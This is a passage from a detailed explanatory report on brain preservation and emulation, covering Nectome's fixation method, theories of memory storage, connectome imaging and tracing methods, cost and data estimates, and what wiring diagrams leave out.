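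The best evidence for the adapted method is the pig preprint, which reports traceable wiring in brains preserved after cardiac arrest. Song has completed the surgery on pigs in four and a half minutes. Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was considering an investment, also watched her test the method on a rat. Song waited five minutes after the rat's heart stopped before starting. She stored half the brain at −32°C and put the other half in an oven at 60°C overnight. Critch chose four slices from each half at random and sent them to a laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and almost equally well preserved, and recommended an investment of $550,000.

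The oven test shows that the tissue is robust, but it provides little evidence about storage for centuries. Song equates twelve hours at 60°C with at least a week at room temperature. If chemical reactions keep slowing at the same rate as the temperature drops to −32°C, the test is equivalent to only about seven months of cold storage. That conversion is deliberately cautious, and the true figure may be much longer, but Nectome bases its expectation that brains will last for centuries or more mainly on chemical theory.

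The most serious objection is that nobody has published a whole human brain whose wiring can be traced. Song's best attempt, on a 46-year-old man who had chosen assisted dying because of motor neurone disease, began about 90 minutes after death. Fluid had collected around the capillaries, the tissue between the cells was indistinct, and some regions had received no fixative. Hayworth didn't think the wiring could be traced. Starting twelve minutes after death should give a better result, but a dying patient may have diseased arteries or have had poor circulation for days, and we can't tell from tests on laboratory animals how much difference that would make.

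Commenters on *Less Dead* raised other doubts. One had declined to invest because the revenue forecasts seemed wildly optimistic, a concern because customers are buying centuries of storage, but he was still leaning towards buying a preservation. Another worried about exaggeration because Eon Systems, a company Song helped to found, had recently claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly, which critics considered misleading. Song replied that "partial upload" was a fairer description.

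Song also claims that Nectome preserves all the information that revival would need. The microscope images show only that the structure is preserved, so the claim also depends on whether memories are stored in that structure.

### What memories are made of

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. The leading theory is that engrams consist of changes at synapses. When two connected neurons are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them gets stronger. The sending side releases more transmitter, and the receiving side adds receptors and enlarges its dendritic spine, the tiny knob on which the synapse sits. The neurons that were active during an experience thus become easier to reactivate together, and a smell or a place that excites a few of them can activate the rest.

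Most of the evidence fits the theory that changes in synapses store long-term memories, but Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, conclude that it has still not been proven. If the theory is right, memories might depend mainly on which neurons connect or on how strong each connection is, and a scan would need to capture different details in each case.

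*Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* supports the first version. Researchers gave mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, so the animals couldn't recall what they had just learned. The neurons active during the original experience had lost their extra synaptic strength but were still connected to each other. When the researchers activated those neurons with light at least eight days later, the mice behaved as if they remembered. Synaptic strength may therefore matter more for retrieving a memory than for keeping it. But the experiment doesn't show how much detail survived, because the light activated cells that the researchers had already labelled.

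A memory may also be hard to recognise in a wiring diagram. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) used electron microscopy to map neurons that had been active while mice learned. The hippocampus is crucial for new memories. The neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with each other, although the simplest version of the theory predicts one. Instead, they had more multi-synaptic boutons, swellings on a nerve fibre that contact several spines at once.

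Other theories put at least part of the memory elsewhere:

- **Inside the neuron.** Learning can change a whole cell's response, for instance by altering its ion channels. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues trained single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets to pause after a particular delay, and argued that the cell itself had learned the timing, because they stimulated its inputs directly in a way that contained no timing pattern.
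- **In self-renewing groups of molecules.** Since synapses keep replacing their proteins, something must keep a strong synapse strong. Tsokas and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, found a candidate in mice. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses, and KIBRA is a protein that holds it at the right ones. Drugs that separated the two disrupted memories that were already a month old, without measurably affecting ordinary transmission between neurons.
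- **In the nucleus.** Chemical tags on DNA can change which genes a neuron uses, sometimes for a long time. In 2018, Bédécarrats, Chen and Glanzman took RNA from sea slugs that had learned to overreact to touch and injected it into untrained slugs, which then overreacted too. Blocking one kind of DNA tag prevented the effect.

The nuclear theory has trouble explaining detailed memories. A neuron has one nucleus and thousands of synapses, so tags on its DNA could easily make the whole cell more sensitive, but it is less clear how they could record a different strength for each synapse. The theories are compatible, though. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* treats changes in the nucleus as one of several processes that may help a memory last. KIBRA and PKMζ act at synapses, so they are more an explanation of how a synaptic memory persists than an alternative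 to the synaptic theory.

Which of these theories is right matters much less for preservation than for scanning. In all of them, memories are stored in relatively stable molecules, and fixation should hold most of those in place. But an electron microscope shows only the shape of a synapse, not whether KIBRA is holding PKMζ there or which tags are on the DNA.

### Memories that outlast silence

Preservation can work only if long-term memories survive when the brain's electrical activity stops, and surgery provides good evidence that they do. Before some operations on the heart or aorta, doctors cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, then halt the circulation. McKenzie and colleagues report that patients wake without major effects on their long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche victims have also kept their memories after long periods without blood flow to the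 brain. A preserved brain would probably lose short-term memories, such as whatever the person was thinking about in the last moments.

These cases rule out ongoing electrical activity as the store of memory, but the patients' cells were still alive, with their synapses largely in place. In August 2026, a team led by the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology reported an experiment that removed many of the synapses as well (Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato et al., *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*).

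The team taught some mice to associate a setting with a mild shock, and others to find sugar pellets in a maze. It then switched on a set of neurons that puts mice into a state like hibernation, and kept the mice in that state for two days. Firing in the hippocampus fell by about 70%, and more than half of the synapses there disappeared, both large and small. After recovery, the first group froze in the setting where they had been shocked, and the second found the pellets as easily as mice that hadn't hibernated, according to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*. Hippocampal neurons that respond to particular places also kept their patterns.

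Multi-synaptic boutons, and clusters of synapses linking neurons involved in the memory, were more likely to survive. For comparison, the team kept other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. These mice also lost many synapses, but their clusters broke up and they forgot what they had learned. Lin told GEN, in *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation*, that the team had found a correlation but had not yet proved that the clusters hold the memory. The drug might have harmed memory in some other way.

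Synapses may still matter despite this result, because the mice took the memory tests after they had recovered, when many spines had grown back in the same places. Something must have survived to guide that regrowth, perhaps the spared clusters, molecules that marked the empty sites, or changes inside the neurons. A wiring diagram made in the middle of hibernation would have shown the clusters but might have missed the other two, even though the living animal could still recover the memory.

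The experiment also suggests that synapse size is a poor guide to which synapses a memory needs. Anyone trying to read memories from a scan may have to look at how synapses are grouped, and perhaps at molecules the scan doesn't show. It is encouraging that a brain can lose half its hippocampal synapses and still remember, but decay after death is unlikely to spare the synapses that memories need. If those are lost, the memories may be lost too, as they were in the anaesthetised mice.

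### How much a synapse can store

Memories may depend on the strengths of synapses, and researchers can estimate how much information those strengths could hold. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a small piece of rat hippocampus and measured its spines, whose size is closely related to the strength of their synapses. Occasionally, one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals and were on the same cell, so any difference in the size of their spines measured how imprecisely the brain sets that size.

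The pairs were almost identical, whereas spines in general varied about 60-fold in volume. That leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes. Picking one of 26 equally likely options conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. For a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the total is

100 trillion × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 59 terabytes

Later work has lowered the estimate. Bromer and colleagues (2018) found only 2.7 bits per synapse in another part of the rat hippocampus, rising to 3.7 after stimulation that strengthened some of the synapses. Samavat and colleagues (2024) used a different method on the original region and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. At 2.7 bits, the total would be 34 terabytes. The number of synapses is a larger source of uncertainty, because a brain with a thousand trillion of them would hold ten times as much.

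Such figures cover only the strengths of synapses. They are not the brain's memory capacity or the size of the file an emulation would need, although people sometimes quote them as one or the other. They leave out the wiring, receptors, ion channels and everything in the nucleus. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the receiving neuron for every synapse would take around 450 terabytes, nearly eight times as much as the strengths (compression would help, since most connections are local). The figures also don't measure how much a person remembers, because many synapses may store the same thing and some of the variation in their sizes may have nothing to do with memory.

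### Has anyone read a memory from preserved tissue?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether preserving a brain could, even in principle, preserve its memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists, some of them engram specialists, how brains store long-term memories, whether a static snapshot of a brain would be enough to extract any, and when emulation might arrive. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through neuronal connections and synaptic strengths, but there was no consensus on which physical features matter or at what scale.

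The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could extract at least some long-term memories from a static snapshot, and the same chance that someone could build a successful emulation from a preserved brain. These matching estimates are odd, since a successful emulation would need far more than a few memories. Perhaps most respondents thought both depended on whether structure alone is enough. The median predictions for successful emulation were about 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

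All three authors work on brain preservation, which could have influenced the questions and who chose to answer them. But the 40% figure does little to promote their field. It is far below the confidence of Song and Hayworth, though still far too high to justify dismissing preservation.

A demonstration would be more persuasive than a poll. Aspirational Neuroscience, a project of the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Carboncopies Foundation, offers $100,000 to the first team to decode a "non-trivial" memory, or some other learned function, from a static map of synapses. The prize was still unclaimed in December 2025, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). In November 2025, the organisers awarded $25,000 each to four papers that they thought had made progress towards this goal.

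A winning experiment might use mice that had each learned to fear one of twenty rooms. The decoders would have to identify the room each mouse feared from the brain maps alone. With only two rooms, they would be right half the time by guessing, and even a real success might mean only that they had found a single difference between the two groups of mice. Labelling the relevant neurons while the mice learned would make the task much easier, but would defeat the purpose, because a preserved person would have no such labels.

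Neuroscientists at the 2025 award meeting disagreed about how complex a memory must be to count as non-trivial. They also disagreed about whether the decoders must reconstruct the circuits the animal uses to retrieve the memory or may use their own decoding method. The organisers have since begun drafting example experiments in several species to clarify what would win.

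## Scanning a brain finely enough to trace its wiring

After preserving a brain, researchers must image it and work out which neurons connect to which. They have done this for the entire nervous systems of worms and fruit flies. In mice and humans, they have done it only for samples of about a cubic millimetre, and the tracings of most neurons in those samples still contain uncorrected errors. No known law of physics prevents scaling up to a whole human brain, but today's methods would be far too slow and expensive.

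### How fine the scan has to be

In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) used an electron microscope to image about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. A typical MRI scan records one number for that volume. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a problem deeper in her brain. The imaged piece contained 16,087 neurons, twice as many glia (cells that support neurons and insulate their fibres), 23 centimetres of blood vessels and about 150 million synapses. The images take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

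Synapses are fairly easy to see, since most are 200 to 800 nanometres wide. Finding which two neurons each synapse connects is much harder, because it means following fibres back to their cell bodies. The thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) are about 50 nanometres across and run tightly alongside one another. In an image made of 50-nanometre points, such an axon would be one point wide and would blur into its neighbours. With 10-nanometre points, it would be five points wide, enough to show a membrane on each side.

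Even rare errors add up over a long fibre. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them. Suppose the software has a probability *p* of losing the axon in any one image. Its chance of following the axon through *n* images is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 50,000, the software gets to the end of the millimetre only 37% of the time. If *p* is one in a million, it succeeds 95% of the time. But some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. Over just 10 centimetres, or five million images, an error rate of one in a million leaves less than a 1% chance of reaching the end. (The formula treats errors as random, whereas real ones cluster in damaged slices and thin fibres.)

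A single break in a traced axon disconnects every synapse beyond it from the cell body. The MICrONS project, which Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, traced one excitatory axon for 18.9 millimetres and found 2,483 synapses along it. If the software had lost that axon near the cell body, nearly all of those synapses would have had no known source neuron, even if every one was clear in the images.

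The receiving side has the same problem. Many synapses sit on spines with very thin necks, and if the software fails to trace the neck, the head of the spine ends up disconnected from its dendrite. When the MICrONS team checked one neuron's outputs, 359 of its 1,412 synapses were on detached spine heads and other fragments that didn't lead back to any cell body.

### Electron microscopes

There are three main ways to image tissue this finely. The table gives typical or best results for each, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

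| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy | X-ray imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 4 nm within a slice, 30 to 40 nm between slices | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | Under 40 nm in small samples, 300 nm planned for a whole human brain |
| Speed of one machine | 100 to 200 million points a second | 17 million points a second | Depends heavily on resolution |
| Molecules it can identify | Very few | More than 20 proteins, in repeated rounds | Very few |
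| Typical failure | Lost or folded slices | Uneven swelling, patchy staining | Radiation damage |

Nearly all existing wiring maps come from electron microscopy. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to cell membranes and make them visible under an electron beam. They then harden the tissue in resin and cut it into slices with a diamond knife. A transmission microscope sends electrons through each slice, while a scanning microscope collects the electrons that come back from its surface. Technicians can also leave the block whole, image its surface, remove 5 to 20 nanometres with an ion beam, and image it again. This gives nearly equal detail in every direction, but it destroys each layer after imaging, so no layer can be imaged again later.

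Losing several slices in a row can make it impossible to match up the axons that cross the gap. The MICrONS team cut its cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into 27,972 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts, day and night, for 12 days so they could stop it if anything went wrong. In the region the team went on to analyse, only about 0.1% of slices were missing, and never two in a row. The team had to change the knife partway through, which split the data into two blocks that it reconstructed separately. Folds in the slices shifted the tissue around them and were the main cause of tracing errors.

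Larger brains need an extra stage of cutting, since current methods work best on slabs about a millimetre thick. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so it would need well over a hundred slabs, and clean cuts get harder as the brain gets bigger.

Imaging the MICrONS sample took five microscopes about six months. The fastest microscopes now split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion points a second in bursts, but average 200 million at best once downtime is included. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that at that rate, twenty microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain with 10-nanometre points. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take a single microscope about 190,000 years, or 19,000 microscopes ten years.

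Electron microscopes reveal few molecules, but software can often classify a synapse as excitatory or inhibitory from its shape. In the human sample, its accuracy was about 87% for excitatory synapses and 85% for inhibitory ones.

### Swelling the tissue

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak a thin section of fixed brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it and anchor its proteins to the gel. They then loosen the proteins' structure and add water. The gel swells and moves the proteins apart while preserving their arrangement. A light microscope can distinguish points about 250 nanometres apart, so if the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, the microscope can distinguish points that were about 16 nanometres apart before the swelling.

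Until recently, light microscopy wasn't good enough to trace every neuron in a piece of tissue. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues did this in mouse cortex with a method called LICONN, using a standard light microscope and the same kind of tracing software used for electron microscopy, with comparable accuracy. They imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. A 91-beam electron microscope would take about 80 years but can cost millions of dollars, so many cheap light microscopes might be competitive. A faster microscope imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution was much too coarse for tracing.

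LICONN's greatest advantage is that researchers can add fluorescent labels for particular proteins and see them in the same images as the wiring. This matters because much of a synapse's behaviour depends on its molecules. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins at excitatory and inhibitory synapses. They also labelled gap junctions, channels about 2 nanometres wide that let current pass directly between cells and are easy to miss with electron microscopy alone. The team then trained software to use the structure to predict the locations of some of the labelled proteins, which could reduce the number of labels needed.

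Expansion would be awkward to scale up to a human brain. Expanding a brain 16-fold in each direction increases its volume about 4,100 times, so a human brain would become roughly five cubic metres of wet gel. Technicians would have to process it in thin sections, keep each section from stretching unevenly, and make sure every label reached every part of every section.

### Barcodes

The research organisation E11 Bio has developed a method called PRISM that reduces the need to follow every fibre without a break. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 distinctive proteins into neurons. Each neuron makes a random combination of them, which fills the cell and serves as a barcode. Researchers then expand the tissue fivefold and stain for the proteins in several rounds. If two fragments on opposite sides of a damaged slice have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron.

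In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did, and let the software match fragments hundreds of micrometres apart. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) combinations. A mouse brain has far more neurons than that, so some must share a barcode, but this causes little confusion if they are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million neurons in a human brain, or slightly more than one in 10,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

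Getting the barcodes into every neuron is harder. The best viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so researchers can't add these barcodes to a brain that is already fixed. A person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, possibly weeks before. Barcoding may therefore be most useful for human scans indirectly, by providing reliable tracings of mouse neurons to train better tracing software.

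### X-rays

X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so they avoid most of the slicing, and researchers can usually image the same sample again by another method. X-ray imaging at this scale requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays, and researchers compete for time on the few available. Finer detail needs a larger dose of radiation, which eventually damages the tissue. In 2023, Bosch and colleagues made out individual synapses by cooling the tissue to very low temperatures and embedding it in a radiation-resistant resin.

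An Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays and has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a human brain would take a little over two years. But SYNAPSE is aiming for 300-nanometre points, each 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre point. Its map should show where cells are and where the large bundles of fibres run, but it won't show synapses. Swelling the tissue before X-raying it might provide the missing resolution, though so far this is only a proposal.

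### Tracing and proofreading

Before tracing anything, software must line up the images, correcting for slices that stretched, cracked or folded. For the human sample, Shapson-Coe and colleagues then used a flood-filling network, a neural network that starts at one point inside a cell and spreads outwards, adding neighbouring points that it classifies as part of the same cell. This produced many small fragments. The 104 neurons that the team later corrected by hand consisted of 365,404 fragments, about 3,500 each. To test whether two fragments belonged together, the software started filling again from each side of the join and checked whether the results agreed.

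The software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. Joining fragments more readily reduces splits but causes more merges. Shapson-Coe and colleagues tried two settings and counted the corrections each neuron needed.

| Setting | Split corrections per neuron | Merge corrections per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins fragments readily | 238 | 400 | 638 |
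| Joins fragments cautiously | 504 | 257 | 761 |

The team chose the cautious setting even though it needed more corrections overall, likely because merges do more harm than splits. A split hides real connections, while a merge creates false ones, and a few merges can fuse many cells into a tangle. In the MICrONS data, 17,753 neurons initially ended up in 7,050 objects. Software can catch some of these mistakes. For example, if an object looks like an axon at one end and a dendrite at the other, and the change occurs where two fibres cross, it is probably two cells.

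People have to fix the remaining errors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron in the human sample. For a pyramidal neuron in the MICrONS data, correcting just the nearby part of the axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 at an outsourced wage of $10 an hour. By September 2024 the MICrONS map had received more than a million corrections, some of them automatic, but only 1,433 of its roughly 84,000 separated neurons had proofread axons, and many of those axons were still incomplete. The software traces dendrites, which are thicker, much more accurately. When it assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron, it chose the right neuron 99% of the time.

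An uncorrected map can be badly wrong about individual connections. In the human sample, the software found a neuron that made at least 19 synapses onto one neighbour, far more than the single synapse most connected pairs share. Proofreading raised the count to 53.

Proofreading a neuron's shape doesn't add the synapses that the software failed to detect. Shapson-Coe and colleagues checked a selection of axons by hand and found that the software missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones. An emulation built directly from that map would have far too little inhibition. The team used these error rates to correct its totals, which raised the inhibitory share of synapses from 26% to 33%, but the correction doesn't show where the missing synapses are. Most connected pairs of neurons share only one synapse, so when the software misses a synapse, the map usually loses the whole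 connection.

Automatic proofreading is improving quickly. Google's PATHFINDER system proposes many ways to assemble the fragments, then uses a second network to assess which assemblies are shaped like real neurons. On high-quality images of mouse brain, it let people proofread 84 times as much in the same time. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that adding synthetic neurons to PATHFINDER's training data has since made it faster and more accurate, but that checking and labelling a fruit fly's brain still takes years of human work.

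### How much data

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Dividing it into 10-nanometre cubes gives 5 × 10¹⁷ points. At two bytes per point, a scan would take up 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reaches the same figure by multiplying the two petabytes of the MICrONS sample by 500. A fly brain scan takes up 106 terabytes, about a ten-thousandth as much.

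Images of a human brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression. That is more than a tenth of the world's digital storage, which one estimate put at 16 zettabytes for 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without making the tracing worse, which would reduce the total to about 16 to 22 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues consider that manageable for a well-funded project, and think existing data-centre networks could carry the images even if the whole scan took only a year.

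Compression might discard information, beyond the wiring, that an emulation turns out to need. The list of connections is tiny compared with the images, so a project could save almost all of the space by deleting the images after tracing. But then nobody could go back to fix an error or look for a feature that researchers later found to be important, and nobody could rescan the brain, because the first scan would have destroyed it.

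### How much money

The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, counting everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Recent work on larval zebrafish has brought this down to around $100. At that price, a human connectome with 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 per neuron it would cost $86 billion.

A human connectome would cost more than the $8.6 trillion today, because mammalian neurons are larger, more intricate and harder to proofread than those of a baby fish. Proofreading 86 billion neurons at 40 hours each would take about 1.7 billion working years. Even if the work went 84 times faster, it would still take about 20 million working years.

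Imaging would also have to get much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at the low end, imaging a human brain with 91-beam machines would cost about $1.7 trillion, or $19 per neuron. A project that bought thousands of identical machines would presumably pay less, but better software alone couldn't lower the cost to $1 per neuron.

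A mouse connectome is much closer. In a 2023 report for Wellcome, the British health charity, Jefferis and colleagues estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion and would account for over 95% of the project's cost. The $1 billion figure looks low for the methods of the time, since proofreading 70 million neurons at $400 each would cost $28 billion.

Proofreading costs have fallen sharply since then. Better images and software in a newer sample of mouse hippocampus made the work about five times more efficient, which suggests a cost of around $80 per neuron. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held throughout the brain, the cost would drop to about $5 per neuron, or $330 million in total. Imaging, at $700 million or more, would then be the larger expense. Whether the gain would hold is very uncertain, because it came from high-quality images, and a whole brain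 would certainly include some bad slices.

### What is finished

By December 2026, researchers had finished wiring maps of several small animals and parts of larger ones.

| Animal | What the map covers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | About ten maps finished, covering both sexes and several ages |
| Female fruit fly | Brain, about 140,000 neurons | Finished in 2024 |
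| Female fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord | Finished in 2026 |
| Male fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord, over 166,000 neurons | Published in final form in September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain | Imaged and traced, with a fully proofread map still to come |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Traced, with a small share of axons proofread |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Traced, with very few neurons proofread |

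*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presents the male fly map, the largest finished map by number of neurons. The map has about 125 million synaptic connections and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. They can also compare it with the female maps, neuron by neuron. One type of neuron, for instance, has two extra branches in the male. Such comparisons are useful for emulating individuals because they begin to show how much wiring differs between animals.

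The larval zebrafish will probably be the next animal to have its whole brain mapped. Januszewski and Jain describe a forthcoming map, made with Harvard, that covers a whole zebrafish brain and includes the molecular types of its neurons. Their team has also released preliminary data that pair one fish's wiring with its brain activity.

Progress in mice is slower. A Harvard-led project with a planned budget of $33 million aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, about 2% of the brain, and the Allen Institute is attempting a similar volume elsewhere. preLights's *Eyewire II* (2026) highlights a new wiring map of the mouse retina, which is useful for studying vision but doesn't increase the share of the brain that researchers have mapped. Some of the field's effort is going into smaller projects. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026)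 profiles Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly map. He now wants to make such imaging available to biologists who lack the equipment, instead of attempting another enormous map.

The largest finished wiring map grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,000 in 2026, an increase of about 550-fold. Another increase of that size would be enough to map a mouse brain, but a human brain would need almost a thousandfold increase beyond that.

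Published figures differ on how much of the human brain researchers have imaged at this resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues give both 0.00007% and 0.000001% for the same sample. The sample's volume is 1.05 cubic millimetres and an average brain's is about 1.2 million, so the correct figure is about 0.00009%. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* rounds this to one-millionth of the brain. The smaller percentage may come from writing one-millionth as 0.000001 and then adding a percent sign. The sample contains a smaller share of the brain's neurons, about one in five million, because most of them are packed into the cerebellum. The 104 neurons that Shapson-Coe and colleagues had proofread when they published are about one in 800 million.

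## The biochemical state that a wiring diagram leaves out

A finished connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses each pair shares. It doesn't show what most of those synapses do to the receiving neuron, and it leaves out signals that bypass synapses. Most of the missing information is in molecules that an electron microscope can't identify. Researchers can infer some of it from the shapes of cells and synapses, and an emulation might not need some of the rest.

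### The missing items

The table lists the main omissions. The third column assumes that fixation went well.

| Missing item | What it does | Does fixed tissue keep it? | Can researchers read it now? | What a model would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a synapse | Makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire | Yes, in the proteins on both sides | Often inferred from images, with errors | Some brakes would act as accelerators |
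| Strength of a synapse | Sets how much one spike matters | Mostly, in its size and receptors | Roughly, from its size | Signals would die out or run out of control |
| Receptor types | Set the sign, speed and length of the response | Yes | Only with a label for each type | Responses would have the wrong timing, or even the wrong sign |
| Ion channels | Make a neuron fire steadily, in bursts or not at all | Yes | A few with labels, the rest guessed from cell type | The right input would produce the wrong spikes |
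| Electrical synapses | Pass current directly between cells | Yes | Hard to see, but labels work in small samples | Some routes through the brain would be missing |
| Neuropeptides and other neuromodulators | Change how whole circuits behave | The cells' machinery, but probably not momentary levels | Partly, from which genes each cell uses | The brain would be stuck in one state |
| Glia | Clear away transmitter, regulate ions and feed neurons | Yes | Their shapes, but little of their chemistry | Neurons would slowly become too excitable or too quiet |
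| Readiness of a synapse to change | Decides whether the next experience strengthens or weakens it | Partly, since some chemical tags change soon after death | A few markers, in small samples | It might behave normally at first but learn wrongly |

Good fixation should preserve most of the molecular information, so the main difficulty is reading it. Imaging a human brain with electron microscopes alone would probably lose that information for good, because the heavy metals and resin used to prepare the tissue make it hard to label proteins afterwards.

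### One diagram, many circuits

*From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) makes the best-known case against relying on wiring alone. It draws on two small nervous systems whose connections biologists had known for decades.

A cluster of about 27 neurons drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Every neuron and synapse in it responds to neuromodulators, which can silence a synapse that is physically present, make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or shut down the whole circuit. The wiring diagram therefore shows a range of circuits that the cluster could form, and the neuromodulators present at a given moment determine which one it does form.

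The other is the worm *C. elegans*, which speeds up when something lightly touches its tail. The touch-sensitive neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one class is essential to the reaction, and only four of the synapses lead to it. For a touch on the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58, both electrical. Researchers discovered this by killing neurons with a laser and watching which touches the worm stopped avoiding. Ranking the connections by number of synapses would have picked out the wrong ones.

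Another of the worm's sensory neurons, ADL, helps it react to a pheromone that other worms release. ADL's chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its electrical synapses make it more likely to join the others. Both sets of connections are always present, so even a perfect wiring diagram would not be enough to predict what the worm will do.

Wiring diagrams are still useful, and Bargmann and Marder never argued otherwise. Researchers used the worm's diagram to choose which neurons to kill, and newer maps have also led to good predictions. *Connectomes* (2026), a review of the field, describes a prediction based on a map from the male fruit fly. The map showed eight neurons that connect to the large fibres that trigger the fly's escape, which suggested that these neurons adjust the escape circuit. Experiments confirmed this, but researchers had to stain the neurons to identify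 their transmitter and stimulate them to learn that they made the fibres more excitable.

The argument is a little weaker against emulation than against trying to understand a circuit from its diagram. A model with the right parameter values would reproduce the effect of the four important synapses even if nobody knew which they were. But someone still has to find those values, and the crab results show that they change with the chemistry.

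### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much signals in a living worm differ from what its wiring would predict. They engineered worms whose neurons fired in response to purple light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron and recorded how the others responded. Their combined recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

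Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met the team's strict standard for a reliable response. A direct synapse made a response more likely, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

A missing response between two wired neurons doesn't prove that the wiring is misleading, because signals along other routes could cancel it. The team therefore built a model that let signals travel along every route at once. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, estimated its sign from gene activity, and used standard assumptions about timing. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger ones, but its *R*² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time.

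The team then used a computer to find the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor. The fit was somewhat better in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and similar molecules in the normal way, which suggested that some of the missing signals travelled outside the synapses.

The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. These types responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. Across the head, Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that reliably communicated in normal worms and reliably failed to in the mutants. They regard 53 as a minimum, since many pairs probably use synapses and peptides together.

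The experiment has some weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain is unhealthy. When free to move, it crawls at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The model's assumptions about timing could explain some of its failures. Peptides need to drift only a short distance in a worm, so they may act more slowly or weakly in a large brain.

### A network without wires

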